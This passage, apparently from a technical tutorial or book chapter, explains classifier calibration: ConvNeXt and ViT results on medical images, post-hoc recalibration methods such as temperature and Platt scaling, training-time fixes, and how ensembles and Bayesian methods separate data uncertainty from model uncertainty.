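ImageNet is an unusual test because it has over a million training photographs in balanced classes, and pretraining sets contain many similar pictures. Hekler and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on four medical datasets with two to seven classes each: 780 breast ultrasound images, 5,586 chest X-rays of children, 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, and 109,309 retinal scans.

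They started with networks pretrained on ImageNet and gave each one a new last layer. They first trained only that layer, then the whole network, with smaller adjustments to the early layers. ResNet and ConvNeXt, the two convolutional designs, were more accurate and better calibrated than ViT and BEiT on all four datasets. This ranking did not depend on whether a network was new or old, and it goes against the 2021 suggestion that moving away from convolutions helps.

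Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolutions suit medical images because they pick out local textures and edges at several scales. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Recalibration was less reliable on these medical datasets than on ImageNet. It worked well on skin lesions but less well on the other three datasets, and the simple temperature methods were more reliable than the flexible ones that had performed best on ImageNet.

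On corrupted skin images, ECE rose with classification error in every network, as it usually does under shift. This included ConvNeXt and BEiT, designs whose calibration had held up on corrupted ImageNet photographs. Hekler and colleagues conclude that the ImageNet result comes from the training, particularly pretraining on vast numbers of similar images, and not from the architecture.

### ConvNeXt in 2026

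*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (August 2026) gives this conclusion some support, although it does not replicate the ImageNet comparison. It tested five designs, including a small ConvNeXt, on subtypes of known classes. For example, a classifier might train on some breeds of dog and then have to recognize other breeds as dogs.

The small ConvNeXt was overconfident in all four comparisons, even on subtypes it had trained on. Its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 4 to 12 percentage points on familiar subtypes and by 20 to 34 points on new ones. In one comparison, its confidence was 95.4% and its accuracy 91.3% on familiar subtypes, against 86.7% and 61.3% on new ones. The paper treats a backbone pretrained on ImageNet as a separate variation, which suggests that the main runs had no such pretraining. The model was also smaller and the datasets were different, so several things could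 explain the difference from the 2025 results. But these results rule out the idea that the ConvNeXt design is inherently underconfident.

Hekler and colleagues recommend ConvNeXt with temperature scaling when calibration matters, a recommendation that fits their results on ordinary and moderately shifted images. Developers who follow it should still compare the network's confidence with its accuracy on the data they plan to use it on, because ConvNeXt was about nine points underconfident in one study and up to 34 points overconfident in another.

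## Can a classifier's confidence be corrected?

Developers can often correct a classifier's confidence without retraining it. Model B, from the discussion of ROC curves, gave half its patients a 0.99 probability of disease and the other half 0.01, but the true frequencies were 0.8 and 0.2. Replacing 0.99 with 0.8 and 0.01 with 0.2 makes the model perfectly calibrated. It also cuts the clinic's cost at a threshold of 0.05 from 2,000 to 500, while the AUC stays at 0.80.

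Adjusting a trained model's probabilities in this way is called *recalibration* (many papers write "post-hoc calibration"). It has four steps:

1. Set aside labelled cases that the training algorithm never uses.
2. Run the trained classifier on them, and fit a function that turns its scores into probabilities matching the outcomes.
3. Freeze the classifier and the function.
4. Measure the corrected probabilities on fresh test data.

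The training data is unsuitable for step 2 because a large network gets almost all of its training examples right, so a function fitted to them would push confidence even closer to 1. The test data must be fresh because the function also fits chance patterns in the held-out data. For example, histogram binning, described next, has an ECE of zero on the cases used to fit it, even if it does badly on new ones.

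Labelled data are scarce, so developers often use the same held-out set to choose a network's settings and to fit the correction, as Guo and colleagues allow. The correction assumes that later cases resemble the held-out ones. When they don't, it can make calibration worse, as it did for the EVA classifier on badly corrupted images.

### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

*Histogram binning* divides the scores into bands and replaces each score with the observed frequency in its band. For the spam filter in the first section, every confidence between 0.9 and 1 becomes 0.88, and every confidence between 0.8 and 0.9 becomes 0.75.

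The method assumes no particular relation between scores and frequencies, but it is crude. An email scored 0.91 and one scored 0.999 get the same corrected confidence, even if the second classification was much more likely to be right. Moving from 0.899 to 0.901 raises the corrected confidence by 13 percentage points. Narrower bands would help with both problems but leave fewer cases in each band. Bayesian binning into quantiles averages over many ways of drawing the bands, giving more weight to those that fit the held-out data well.

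*Isotonic regression* sets the score bands from the data. It assumes only that the true frequency never falls as the score rises, and it finds the non-decreasing function with the smallest squared error on the held-out cases. Its algorithm, *pool adjacent violators*, is the same merging procedure used to draw the CORP reliability diagram.

One merge can trigger others. Suppose six sorted cases have outcomes 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1. The third and fourth are out of order, so they merge, with an average of 0.5. The second case, at 1, is now too high and joins them, which raises the average to 2/3. The fifth, at 0, is too low and also joins, which lowers the average to 0.5. The fitted values are 0, then 0.5 four times, then 1.

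With so few cases, isotonic regression overfits. Based on a single outcome, it gives a probability of 1 to any new case that scores at least as high as the sixth, and the log loss is infinite if that prediction is wrong. It also produces flat stretches, as histogram binning does. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison of recalibration methods, describes two variants that address these problems.

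Centred isotonic regression places each group's frequency at its average score and joins the points with straight lines. Different scores then get different probabilities, except possibly at the two ends of the score range.

Venn-Abers calibration fits isotonic regression twice for each new case, first treating the case as negative and then as positive. The six emails from the ROC example had scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and outcomes of 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. If a new email scores 0.7, the first fit gives p₀ = 1/3 and the second gives p₁ = 1. This wide gap shows that six emails are too few for a reliable estimate. To get a single number, the method computes p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁), which is 0.6 here.

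### Platt scaling

John Platt proposed his method in 1999 for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier whose scores are not probabilities. For a two-class model with logit z, it computes

corrected probability = σ(a × z + b)

where σ is the S-shaped function of logistic regression. The number a stretches or shrinks the logits, and b shifts them all by the same amount. The developer chooses the values that give the lowest log loss on the held-out data. With only two numbers to fit, Platt scaling needs far fewer cases than binning does.

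The shift is useful when the positive class is rarer or more common than in the training data. In the earlier medical test, if half the people have the disease, the right probabilities are 0.9 after a positive result and 0.1 after a negative one. If only 1% have it, they are 0.083 and 0.001. Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −4.6 makes both corrections by moving the logits from 2.2 to −2.4 and from −2.2 to −6.8.

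Platt scaling assumes that the true logit is a straight-line function of the model's logit. This holds exactly if the scores in each class are normally distributed with equal variance, but fails if, for example, the true frequency levels off at 0.9, as in the earlier case of model mismatch.

Some software applies the formula to the model's probabilities instead of its logits. In that case, no choice of a and b leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the correction distorts even a perfectly calibrated model. In Berta and colleagues' tests, this version made classical models for tabular data worse, while the version that uses logits was among the best methods for two-class problems.

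### Temperature scaling

*Temperature scaling* divides all the logits by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The table shows what this does to a case with logits 4, 1 and 0.

| T | Logits after division | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 2, 0 | 0.997, 0.002, 0.0003 |
| 1 | 4, 1, 0 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 |
| 2 | 2, 0.5, 0 | 0.74, 0.16, 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.4, 0.1, 0 | 0.41, 0.31, 0.28 |

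A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Dividing every logit by the same temperature leaves the largest logit the largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change.

Developers usually choose the temperature with the lowest log loss on the held-out data. The search is easier with β = 1/T, the number that multiplies the logits. For one case with true class y, the slope of the log loss with respect to β is

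Σₖ pₖzₖ − z_y

or the average logit, weighted by the predicted probabilities, minus the logit of the true class. This slope never falls as β rises, so a program can find the minimum by *bisection*: it halves the range repeatedly and keeps the half in which the slope changes sign.

For model B, the average slope is positive when confidence is above 0.8 and negative when it is below. Confidence is 0.99 at β = 1, 0.91 at β = 0.5 and 0.76 at β = 0.25, so the right β lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Bisection narrows this range to β = 0.30, or T = 3.3, where B's probabilities match model A's. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that bisection was faster than four existing programs, with equal or lower test loss.

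A simpler rule is to choose the temperature at which average confidence equals accuracy on the held-out data. In *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023), Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues compared this rule with the usual one on eight combinations of image network and dataset. The two rules' ECEs never differed by more than half a percentage point. For VGG19, the most overconfident network, ECE fell from 19.9% to 5.3% with the usual rule (T = 2.14) and to 4.8% with the simpler one (T = 2.28). The simpler rule had a clear advantage only in artificial settings.

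Scaling a classifier's scores by a single number can remove all miscalibration under strong assumptions. Berta and colleagues (2025) prove this for a linear model with two equally common classes, if the inputs in each class follow normal distributions that differ only in their centres. If one class is more common, the correction also needs a shift, as in Platt scaling.

Outside such cases, one temperature may not be enough. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time when its confidence is 0.6, and 99% of the time when its confidence is 0.9. Correcting the first error requires a higher temperature and correcting the second requires a lower one, so any change in temperature makes at least one of them worse.

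### Why the richest method lost in 2017

Two extensions of Platt scaling can treat the classes differently. *Vector scaling* multiplies each class's logit by one number and adds another, with a separate pair of numbers for each class. *Matrix scaling* replaces the list of logits z with Wz + b, where W is a full matrix of weights and b is a list of shifts, so each corrected logit can depend on all the original ones. With K classes, vector scaling fits 2K numbers and matrix scaling fits K(K + 1).

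Guo and colleagues tested these methods on image and text classifiers in 2017. The table gives the ECE of their 110-layer ResNet, measured with 15 bins.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4.60% | 16.53% |
| Histogram binning | 0.58% | 2.66% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.81% | 4.99% |
| Bayesian binning | 0.54% | 5.46% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.83% | 1.26% |
| Vector scaling | 0.88% | 1.32% |
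| Matrix scaling | 1.00% | 25.49% |

Matrix scaling includes temperature scaling as a special case, so it can always fit the held-out data at least as well. On CIFAR-100, it had 10,100 parameters and only 5,000 held-out images, or 50 per class. It could therefore overfit those images almost as closely as a large network overfits its training data, and so it failed on new images. Matrix scaling worked on CIFAR-10, which also had 5,000 held-out images but needed only 110 parameters. On a dataset of 200 bird species, with 40,200 parameters and 2,897 held-out images, it raised ECE from 9.19% to 21.13%.

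Vector scaling did almost as well as temperature scaling because it found almost the same correction, with nearly equal multipliers for all classes. Guo and colleagues concluded that "network miscalibration is intrinsically low dimensional". Histogram binning had a lower ECE than temperature scaling for the ResNet on CIFAR-10, for pictures of cars and for house numbers, so their claim that temperature scaling beat every other method on the image tasks is slightly exaggerated.

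These comparisons used ECE, which makes binning look better than it is because it doesn't measure any loss of discrimination. The binning methods also tended to change the predicted classes and reduce accuracy.

### What newer methods add

CalArena ranks methods by how much they improve the Brier score. Recalibrating model B improves its score by 0.036. Assigning every patient a probability of 0.5 would also bring ECE to zero but would worsen the Brier score by 0.054. A function that receives only the model's probabilities cannot improve the model's discrimination, so any true improvement in the Brier score must come from better calibration.

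The benchmark covers about 1,800 model-dataset pairs. Its main result is each method's win rate, the share of competing methods it beats in an average experiment. Berta and colleagues also included the uncorrected model among the competitors.

| Task | Uncorrected model | Best correction |
|---|---|---|
| Classical models, tabular data, two classes | about 0.5 | about 0.6 |
| Newer models, tabular data, two classes | below 0.5 | above 0.7 |
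| Images, two classes | below 0.2 | above 0.8 |
| Classical models, tabular data, more classes | below 0.5 | almost 0.7 |
| Images, more classes | below 0.2 | almost 0.95 |

Recalibration was clearly worthwhile for image networks. For classical models with two classes, no method consistently beat leaving the probabilities alone.

On average, the three best methods for two classes were quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on logits and beta calibration, each a modest extension of temperature scaling. Quadratic scaling adds a multiple of the squared logit to Platt's formula. Beta calibration computes σ(a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + c), which is Platt scaling if a equals b and otherwise allows a lopsided curve. On 104 two-class datasets, *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) found that quadratic scaling was better than simpler versions when there were many held-out cases, but about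 equal when there were few.

With more than two classes, the best method on average was structured matrix scaling. It fits the same K(K + 1) parameters as matrix scaling but penalizes large values, with separate penalties for the shifts, each class's own multiplier and the links between classes. It adjusts these penalties to the number of classes and held-out cases. Ordinary matrix scaling barely improved on temperature scaling. The success of the structured version shows that the way parameters are regularized matters more than their number, which undercuts Guo and colleagues' claim that a correction with tens of thousands of parameters will overfit a small held-out set even with regularization.

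Structured matrix scaling was too slow to test on ImageNet, because with 1,000 classes it would have to fit about a million parameters. Ensemble temperature scaling came first there, with a win rate of almost 1. It mixes the temperature-scaled probabilities with the original ones and equal probabilities for all classes, and fits the three weights along with the temperature. Plain temperature scaling came third.

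Berta and colleagues found that isotonic regression and histogram binning made the ImageNet probabilities worse. They fitted a separate function for each of the 1,000 classes, which left very few positive cases for each function, and then rescaled the results to sum to one. Hekler and colleagues found that isotonic regression beat temperature scaling on ImageNet, but they pooled the cases from all classes and fitted one function. This difference in method probably explains the apparent conflict.

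A win rate shows how often a method wins but not by how much, so a developer who already uses temperature scaling may gain little by switching. The two-class image results come from only 13 experiments, and the benchmark contains no language models. The group that built the benchmark also developed quadratic scaling and structured matrix scaling. The code and data are public, so others can check the ranking.

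### Changing the training instead

Developers can also try to prevent overconfidence during training. Four common methods stop the training algorithm from rewarding unlimited confidence.

Label smoothing, described in the last section, lowers the target for the correct class. With targets of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by ln(0.9/0.05) = 2.9, so widening the gap further raises the loss.

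*Focal loss* multiplies the log loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the correct class. With γ = 2, an example at p = 0.9 contributes a hundredth of its usual loss, so training does little to raise the network's confidence on easy examples. Focal loss is not a proper scoring rule. If the true probability in a two-class problem is 0.8, the expected loss is lowest at a stated probability of about 0.63. This pull towards underconfidence can offset the overconfidence that comes from overfitting, but the two won't necessarily cancel.

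*Entropy regularization* multiplies the entropy of the network's predicted probabilities by a constant and subtracts the result from the loss, so training favors probabilities that are more spread out across the classes. With two classes and a constant of 0.5, the loss on a training example is lowest when the network gives the correct class a probability of about 0.90.

*Mixup* trains a classifier on blends of examples. If an image is 70% cat photograph and 30% dog photograph, its targets are 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog".

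*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* compares three of these methods with ordinary training. The table gives ECE for a 50-layer ResNet on three image datasets and for the language model Llama3-8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.4% | 9.2% | 5.5% | 17.2% |
| Label smoothing | 3.7% | 4.0% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
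| Focal loss | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.6% | 13.0% |
| Mixup | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.3% | 10.5% |

All three methods usually reduced ECE, but none came close to fixing the language model's calibration. Focal loss also lowered accuracy on the images by up to 1.5 percentage points. Mixup raised accuracy on the two CIFAR datasets and lowered it on the other two.

The comparison leaves out temperature scaling, which takes a fraction of a second and might have removed much of the ordinary network's error. According to Berta and colleagues' 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues showed in 2021 that changing the training loss can improve calibration before recalibration but not after it.

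In an invented example, half the images are easy and half are hard, and two networks each correctly classify 99% of the easy images and 85% of the hard ones. The network with ordinary training has a confidence of 0.9999 on easy images and 0.97 on hard ones. The network trained with label smoothing, in an extreme case, has a confidence of 0.90 on every image. The Brier score here measures how well confidence predicts whether the answer is correct.

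| Network | ECE before | Brier score before | ECE after | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.065 | 0.076 | 0 | 0.069 |
| Label smoothing | 0.020 | 0.074 | 0 | 0.074 |

Before recalibration, label smoothing looks better on both measures. A temperature of 2 then corrects the ordinary network's confidences to exactly the right values, 0.99 for easy images and 0.85 for hard ones. The smoothed network has the same confidence in easy and hard images, so the best correction gives every image 0.92. Real label smoothing does not erase the difference completely, but the example is a good reason to compare training methods after recalibration as well as before.

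### Choosing when to stop training

Developers often keep the version of a network with the lowest log loss on held-out data. That loss reflects both miscalibration and poor discrimination between classes, but recalibration can repair only the miscalibration. As training continues, a network can become more overconfident while still getting better at telling the classes apart, so a later version may perform better once recalibrated.

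In their 2025 paper, Berta and colleagues recommend fitting a temperature after every epoch and keeping the version of the model with the lowest log loss after that correction. Suppose the loss is 0.50 at epoch 60 and 0.62 at epoch 200, and fitting a temperature lowers these to 0.48 and 0.42. Their method would keep the model from epoch 200, whereas the usual rule of choosing the lowest uncorrected loss would keep the one from epoch 60.

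Two image networks were trained ten times each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of house-number images. Temperature scaling reduced the test loss of the versions picked by the usual rule, and picking versions by the new rule reduced it further. The new rule also helped on most of the 65 tabular datasets with at least 10,000 samples, though results on smaller or easier datasets were noisy. Keeping the most accurate version often gave a poor log loss on tabular data, even after temperature scaling.

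This advice conflicts with *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, which treats the early, better-calibrated network as the model to imitate. If a developer can recalibrate the final network after training, good calibration halfway through is a weak reason to prefer the early one. The early network may still be useful when no suitable held-out data exist for recalibration.

### Errors that rank above correct answers

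Suppose a spam filter misclassifies one email with 0.97 confidence and correctly classifies another with 0.80 confidence. A temperature of 2 lowers these confidences to 0.85 and 0.67. With two classes, every temperature keeps the order of the scores, so a person who checks the least confident predictions first will still reach the correct one before the wrong one, however well calibrated the filter is.

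With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. Logits of 2, 0 and 0 give a confidence of 0.79, and logits of 1.2, 0 and −10 give 0.77. At a temperature of 2, the confidences are 0.58 and 0.64, so the second input ranks higher. The change depends only on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes, and the new order may be better or worse at separating errors from correct answers.

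Even a flexible correction function is limited if it uses only the classifier's score. If an easy email and a hard one both have a score of 0.8, the function gives them the same result. Separating them requires further information, such as the features the network extracts from the input or the predictions of other models.

Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration*, use the network's features to compare each image with similar held-out images and sort the predictions into probably correct and probably incorrect. They apply ordinary isotonic regression to the first group and a modified version to the second, which pushes confidence towards equal probabilities for all classes without changing the predicted class. They report fewer confident errors than with isotonic regression alone or focal loss on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a "competitive" ECE.

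The claim is plausible, because the features can contain information that the scores lack. But a temperature of 100 would remove nearly all confident errors by lowering the network's confidence on every input. A fair test would also count the correct predictions that drop to low confidence.

For example, suppose a network with ten classes makes 1,000 confident predictions, of which 100 are wrong. The sorting step marks 150 as probably incorrect, and 70 of these are. Lowering their confidence to about 0.1 leaves 30 confident errors instead of 100. However, the other 80 are correct, so 53% of the marked group is right and a confidence of 0.1 is much too low. Across all 1,000 predictions, this adds about 0.065 to the ECE.

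A developer could keep the same sorting step but give the marked predictions a confidence of 0.53 and the others 0.96. This would separate the two groups just as well, and both would be calibrated. In this example, the benefit comes entirely from the sorting. Gharoun and colleagues argue that calibrating incorrect predictions is generally uninformative because it cannot make them correct. But nobody knows in advance which predictions are incorrect, and a user deciding whether to check a marked answer needs to know that about half of them are right.

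## What do ensembles and Bayesian methods add?

Recalibration gives two emails with the same score the same corrected confidence, even if one is ambiguous and the other is unlike anything in the training data. Ensembles and Bayesian methods use more information, usually by comparing the predictions of several models or several versions of one model. Averaging these predictions often improves accuracy, and the spread between them can indicate why a case is uncertain.

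### Two reasons for a 50% prediction

Suppose a classifier gives a handwritten digit a 50% probability of being a 1 and a 50% probability of being a 7. The digit may be so carelessly written that half of all people would read it as a 1 and half as a 7. Or it may be a clear 7 in a style that the training data lacked. More training data would help with the unfamiliar style but not with the careless writing, and you can't tell from the probabilities alone which problem this is.

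*Data uncertainty*, often called aleatoric uncertainty, is doubt that remains because the case itself is ambiguous. *Model uncertainty*, often called epistemic uncertainty, is doubt that more training data could remove. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of a weather forecaster, who can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can give 20% as a best estimate while being very unsure of it for lack of data. The paper adds that the source of the doubt may not matter to someone who simply has to decide. It does matter to a developer choosing which new examples to pay experts to label, because labelling more ambiguous cases would waste money.

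### Splitting the entropy

The usual way to separate the two kinds compares the predictions of several models, called *members*. It uses entropy, which measures in bits how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

A 50:50 prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and a prediction that gives one class all the probability has an entropy of 0. If pₘ is the prediction of member m, and p̄ is the average over all M members, then

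H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + (1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ ‖ p̄)

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the members' average entropy, which represents data uncertainty. The second term is their disagreement, which represents model uncertainty. It is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and is also called the *mutual information*. The table applies this split to three pairs of members with the same average.

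| Member 1's probability of a 7 | Member 2's | Average | Total (bits) | Data uncertainty | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains the first term. If we knew which member was right, there would be no model uncertainty, and that member's entropy would measure the data uncertainty. Since we don't know which is right, we average their entropies.

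*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that this interpretation is exact only if every member is calibrated. Two networks might both give 50:50 for the unfamiliar 7 because neither has learned the style. The split would then count the full bit of uncertainty as data uncertainty, although more training data would remove it.

### Five ways to average

*Bayesian model averaging* is the method that the others approximate. It starts with a prior, which gives each possible setting θ of the weights a probability before training. The training data D then change this into a posterior, p(θ | D), which favours settings that fit the labels. The prediction averages over all settings:

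p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Averaging reduces overconfidence in the earlier case of a wording that appears in only one training email, which was spam. Ordinary training pushes the probability of spam for that wording towards 1. If we instead start by treating every spam frequency from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then average over the posterior, the probability is 2/3. If the wording had appeared in 1,000 emails, 800 of them spam, the probability would be 0.80, almost exactly the observed frequency. Averaging therefore lowers confidence a lot when data are scarce and hardly at all when they are plentiful.

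The result of Bayesian averaging depends on the prior and on whether any setting of the weights describes the data well. For a large network, the average over all weight settings is also too hard to compute exactly. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) analysed a simplified two-class network in which only the last layer learns. In that network, Bayesian averaging with the strength of the prior chosen from the training data was well calibrated, but it had a higher classification error than an optimally tuned ordinary classifier.

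*Deep ensembles*, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed in 2017, need no explicit prior. The developer trains several networks on the same data, each with its own random starting weights and order of examples, and averages their probabilities. A five-member ensemble takes five times the computation for both training and prediction, according to *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026). The method relies on different starting weights leading to different errors, because networks that all make the same mistake show no disagreement.

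*Monte Carlo dropout* gets varied predictions from one network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. In 2016 Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on during prediction, running the same input through the network many times and treating the results as draws from an approximate posterior. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) uses 20 passes, with 20% of the units off for images. Training takes no more computation than usual, but each prediction takes 20 times as much. The predictions can also be too similar across passes. *VOLTA* (2026) cites earlier work that attributed the method's poor calibration to this lack of diversity.

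The *Laplace approximation* starts from a trained network and measures how steeply the loss rises around its weights. It then approximates the posterior with a normal distribution centred on those weights. The more steeply the loss rises in a direction, the narrower the distribution is in that direction. The prediction averages over this distribution. Developers often apply the method only to the last layer, which takes less computation but ignores uncertainty about the earlier layers. Even when applied to every layer, the approximation ignores very different weights that might fit the data equally well.

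Suppose a two-class network has a logit of 2.2, which gives a confidence of 0.90. If the Laplace approximation gives that logit a standard deviation of 1, the average probability is 0.87. If the standard deviation is 2, the average is 0.80. Confidence drops because the S-shaped curve flattens as it rises, as in the earlier logistic regression example. In Clarté and colleagues' two-class model, the Laplace approximation was always less confident than the ordinary classifier but made the same classification errors.

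*Evidential networks* use one set of weights instead of averaging over many. The network outputs a positive number for each class, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities. With two classes, outputs of (1, 1) make every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, while (50, 50) concentrates the distribution near 0.5. Both distributions average 0.5, but the model uncertainty is 0.28 bits for the first and less than 0.01 bits for the second. A single pass is enough if the network can learn how much evidence it has for each input.

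| Method | Networks trained | Passes per prediction | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of five | 5 | 5 | Different starting weights lead to different errors |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | about 20 | Switching off units imitates drawing plausible weights |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1 | 1, plus samples of the last layer | Plausible weights lie close to the trained ones |
| Evidential network | 1 | 1 | The network can learn how much evidence it has |

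### Calibrated members, underconfident average

Averaging the members' predictions usually lowers confidence, which helps if the members are overconfident. If they are already calibrated, it can make the ensemble underconfident. Wu and Gales (2021) prove this in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*

1. Each member gives its own top class at least as much probability as it gives the ensemble's top class, so the ensemble's confidence is at most the members' average confidence.
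2. If the members are calibrated, their average confidence equals their average accuracy.
3. If the ensemble is more accurate than its average member, its confidence must therefore be lower than its accuracy.

An ensemble that averages its members' probabilities can be underconfident even when every member is calibrated. For example, three spam filters might each always have a confidence of 0.8, be right 80% of the time and make errors independently. All three agree on 52% of emails, where the average probability of their shared answer is 0.8 but that answer is right 98.5% of the time. On the other 48%, two filters outvote the third, and the average probability of the majority's answer is 0.6, but that answer is right 80% of the time. Overall, the ensemble has an accuracy of about 90% and an average confidence of about 70%.

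Averaging loses information, because agreement among three independent filters is stronger evidence than the output of one. The effect is smaller in real networks trained on the same data, because they make many of the same errors, but it still occurs. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) used deep ensembles to forecast ENSO, the Pacific climate pattern that includes El Niño. The ensembles were well calibrated, but almost all of their members had a better expected calibration error (ECE).

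Temperature scaling corrected the ENSO ensembles, and it would also work for the three filters. Applying a temperature of 1/3 to the averaged probabilities raises 0.8 to 0.985 and 0.6 to 0.77, close to the true frequencies of 0.985 and 0.80. Rahaman and Thiery called averaging first and then calibrating "pool-then-calibrate" in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020).

Wu and Gales tested scaling before and after averaging on CIFAR-100. An ensemble of LeNets, the old design that was close to calibrated in Guo and colleagues' test, had an ECE of 11.6%. Scaling the members before averaging reduced this to 3.2%, and scaling the average reduced it to 2.2%. For three designs more accurate than LeNet, the two orders gave nearly the same ECE, between 1.6% and 2.1%. However, on one dataset of crack patterns, *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems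 in Mechanics* (2022) found that scaling first did much worse than averaging without scaling.

A developer can also scale the members' logits before averaging, using one shared temperature chosen to minimize the ensemble's loss, as *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) does. Either way, the developer should fit the temperature to the ensemble's probabilities, because those are the ones people will use.

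### How much the methods help

In the largest tests, ensembles and Bayesian methods have only a small advantage on familiar data. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared 19 methods, 18 of them on ImageNet, with the same pretrained 50-layer ResNet. They used the AUC to measure how well each method separated errors from correct predictions. Most methods, including deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, scored within 0.014 of an ordinary network. Two evidential methods scored considerably higher but classified less accurately, and their advantage disappeared when the researchers required similar accuracy.

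The methods ranked differently on calibration. The Laplace approximation and temperature scaling were no better than the ordinary network at picking out errors, but had a much lower ECE. Both use held-out data, which most of the other methods do not, so the comparison somewhat favours them. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026), summarizing earlier work, similarly describes last-layer Laplace as competitive with deep ensembles on calibration with negligible extra overhead, and Monte Carlo dropout as generally worse than both. Temperature scaling is a sensible first thing to try for someone who already has a trained network and only wants better probabilities on familiar data.

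Results on small datasets are a poor guide to which method to choose for larger ones. Mucsányi and colleagues tested methods on 13 tasks, and for nine of them the rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation of 0.5 or less.

The ranking also depends on the task. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) compared 14 methods by how well their estimates of model uncertainty identified *regret*, the part of the loss that a perfect model would have avoided. Measuring regret requires the true class probabilities, so they used CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each of 10,000 images. The table shows how closely the ranking by regret matched rankings by other tests. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

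| Other ranking | Correlation with ranking by regret |
|---|---|
| Regret again, with new random seeds | 0.93 |
| Declining to answer uncertain cases | 0.96 |
| Choosing examples to label | 0.18 |
| Detecting images of similar but unknown classes | 0.18 |
| Detecting very different images | 0.04 |

The method that best detects unfamiliar images may therefore be poor at finding a network's avoidable errors on familiar ones. Paplhám and colleagues used one network design per dataset and three to five seeds, so the exact ranking of the methods matters less than the fact that the rankings differ between tasks.

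### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics of the entropy split but doubt that its terms measure what their names suggest. Their main example compares two states of knowledge about a two-class case. In the first, the true probability is either 0 or 1, with equal chance. In the second, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, which is the usual way to represent complete ignorance. Model uncertainty should be highest under complete ignorance, but mutual information, the term meant to measure it, is 1 bit in the first state and only 0.28 bits in the second. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than lack of knowledge.

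They also object to treating total uncertainty as the sum of model uncertainty and data uncertainty. Before any training, both total and model uncertainty should be at their maximum. If the two maxima are equal, data uncertainty must be zero, even if the cases are ambiguous.

Their experiments suggest that this matters in practice. When they trained ensembles of ten networks on growing shares of CIFAR-10, the estimate of data uncertainty started high and fell, although adding training images cannot make a test image less ambiguous. They also trained models to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on shapes closer and closer to a square. The deep ensemble correctly classed most of the resulting increase in uncertainty as data uncertainty, while the Laplace approximation classed most of it as model uncertainty.

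Paplhám and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote Wimmer and colleagues' critique, answer its main example by showing that a Bayesian model's mutual information equals its expected regret under log loss. In both of the example's states, the best available prediction is 50:50, with an expected loss of 1 bit. Someone who knew the true probability would lose nothing in the first state and 0.72 bits on average in the second. Knowing it would therefore reduce the expected loss by 1 bit in the first state and 0.28 bits in the second. Mutual information is a sensible measure of this avoidable loss, but a developer who wants to measure ignorance needs a different measure.

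An alternative is to measure uncertainty with variance. If p is the probability that an ensemble member assigns to a class, the average of p(1 − p) across members represents data uncertainty for that class, and the variance of p represents model uncertainty. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proposed measures of this kind, and *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts them on the grounds that they avoid the faults that Wimmer and colleagues found.

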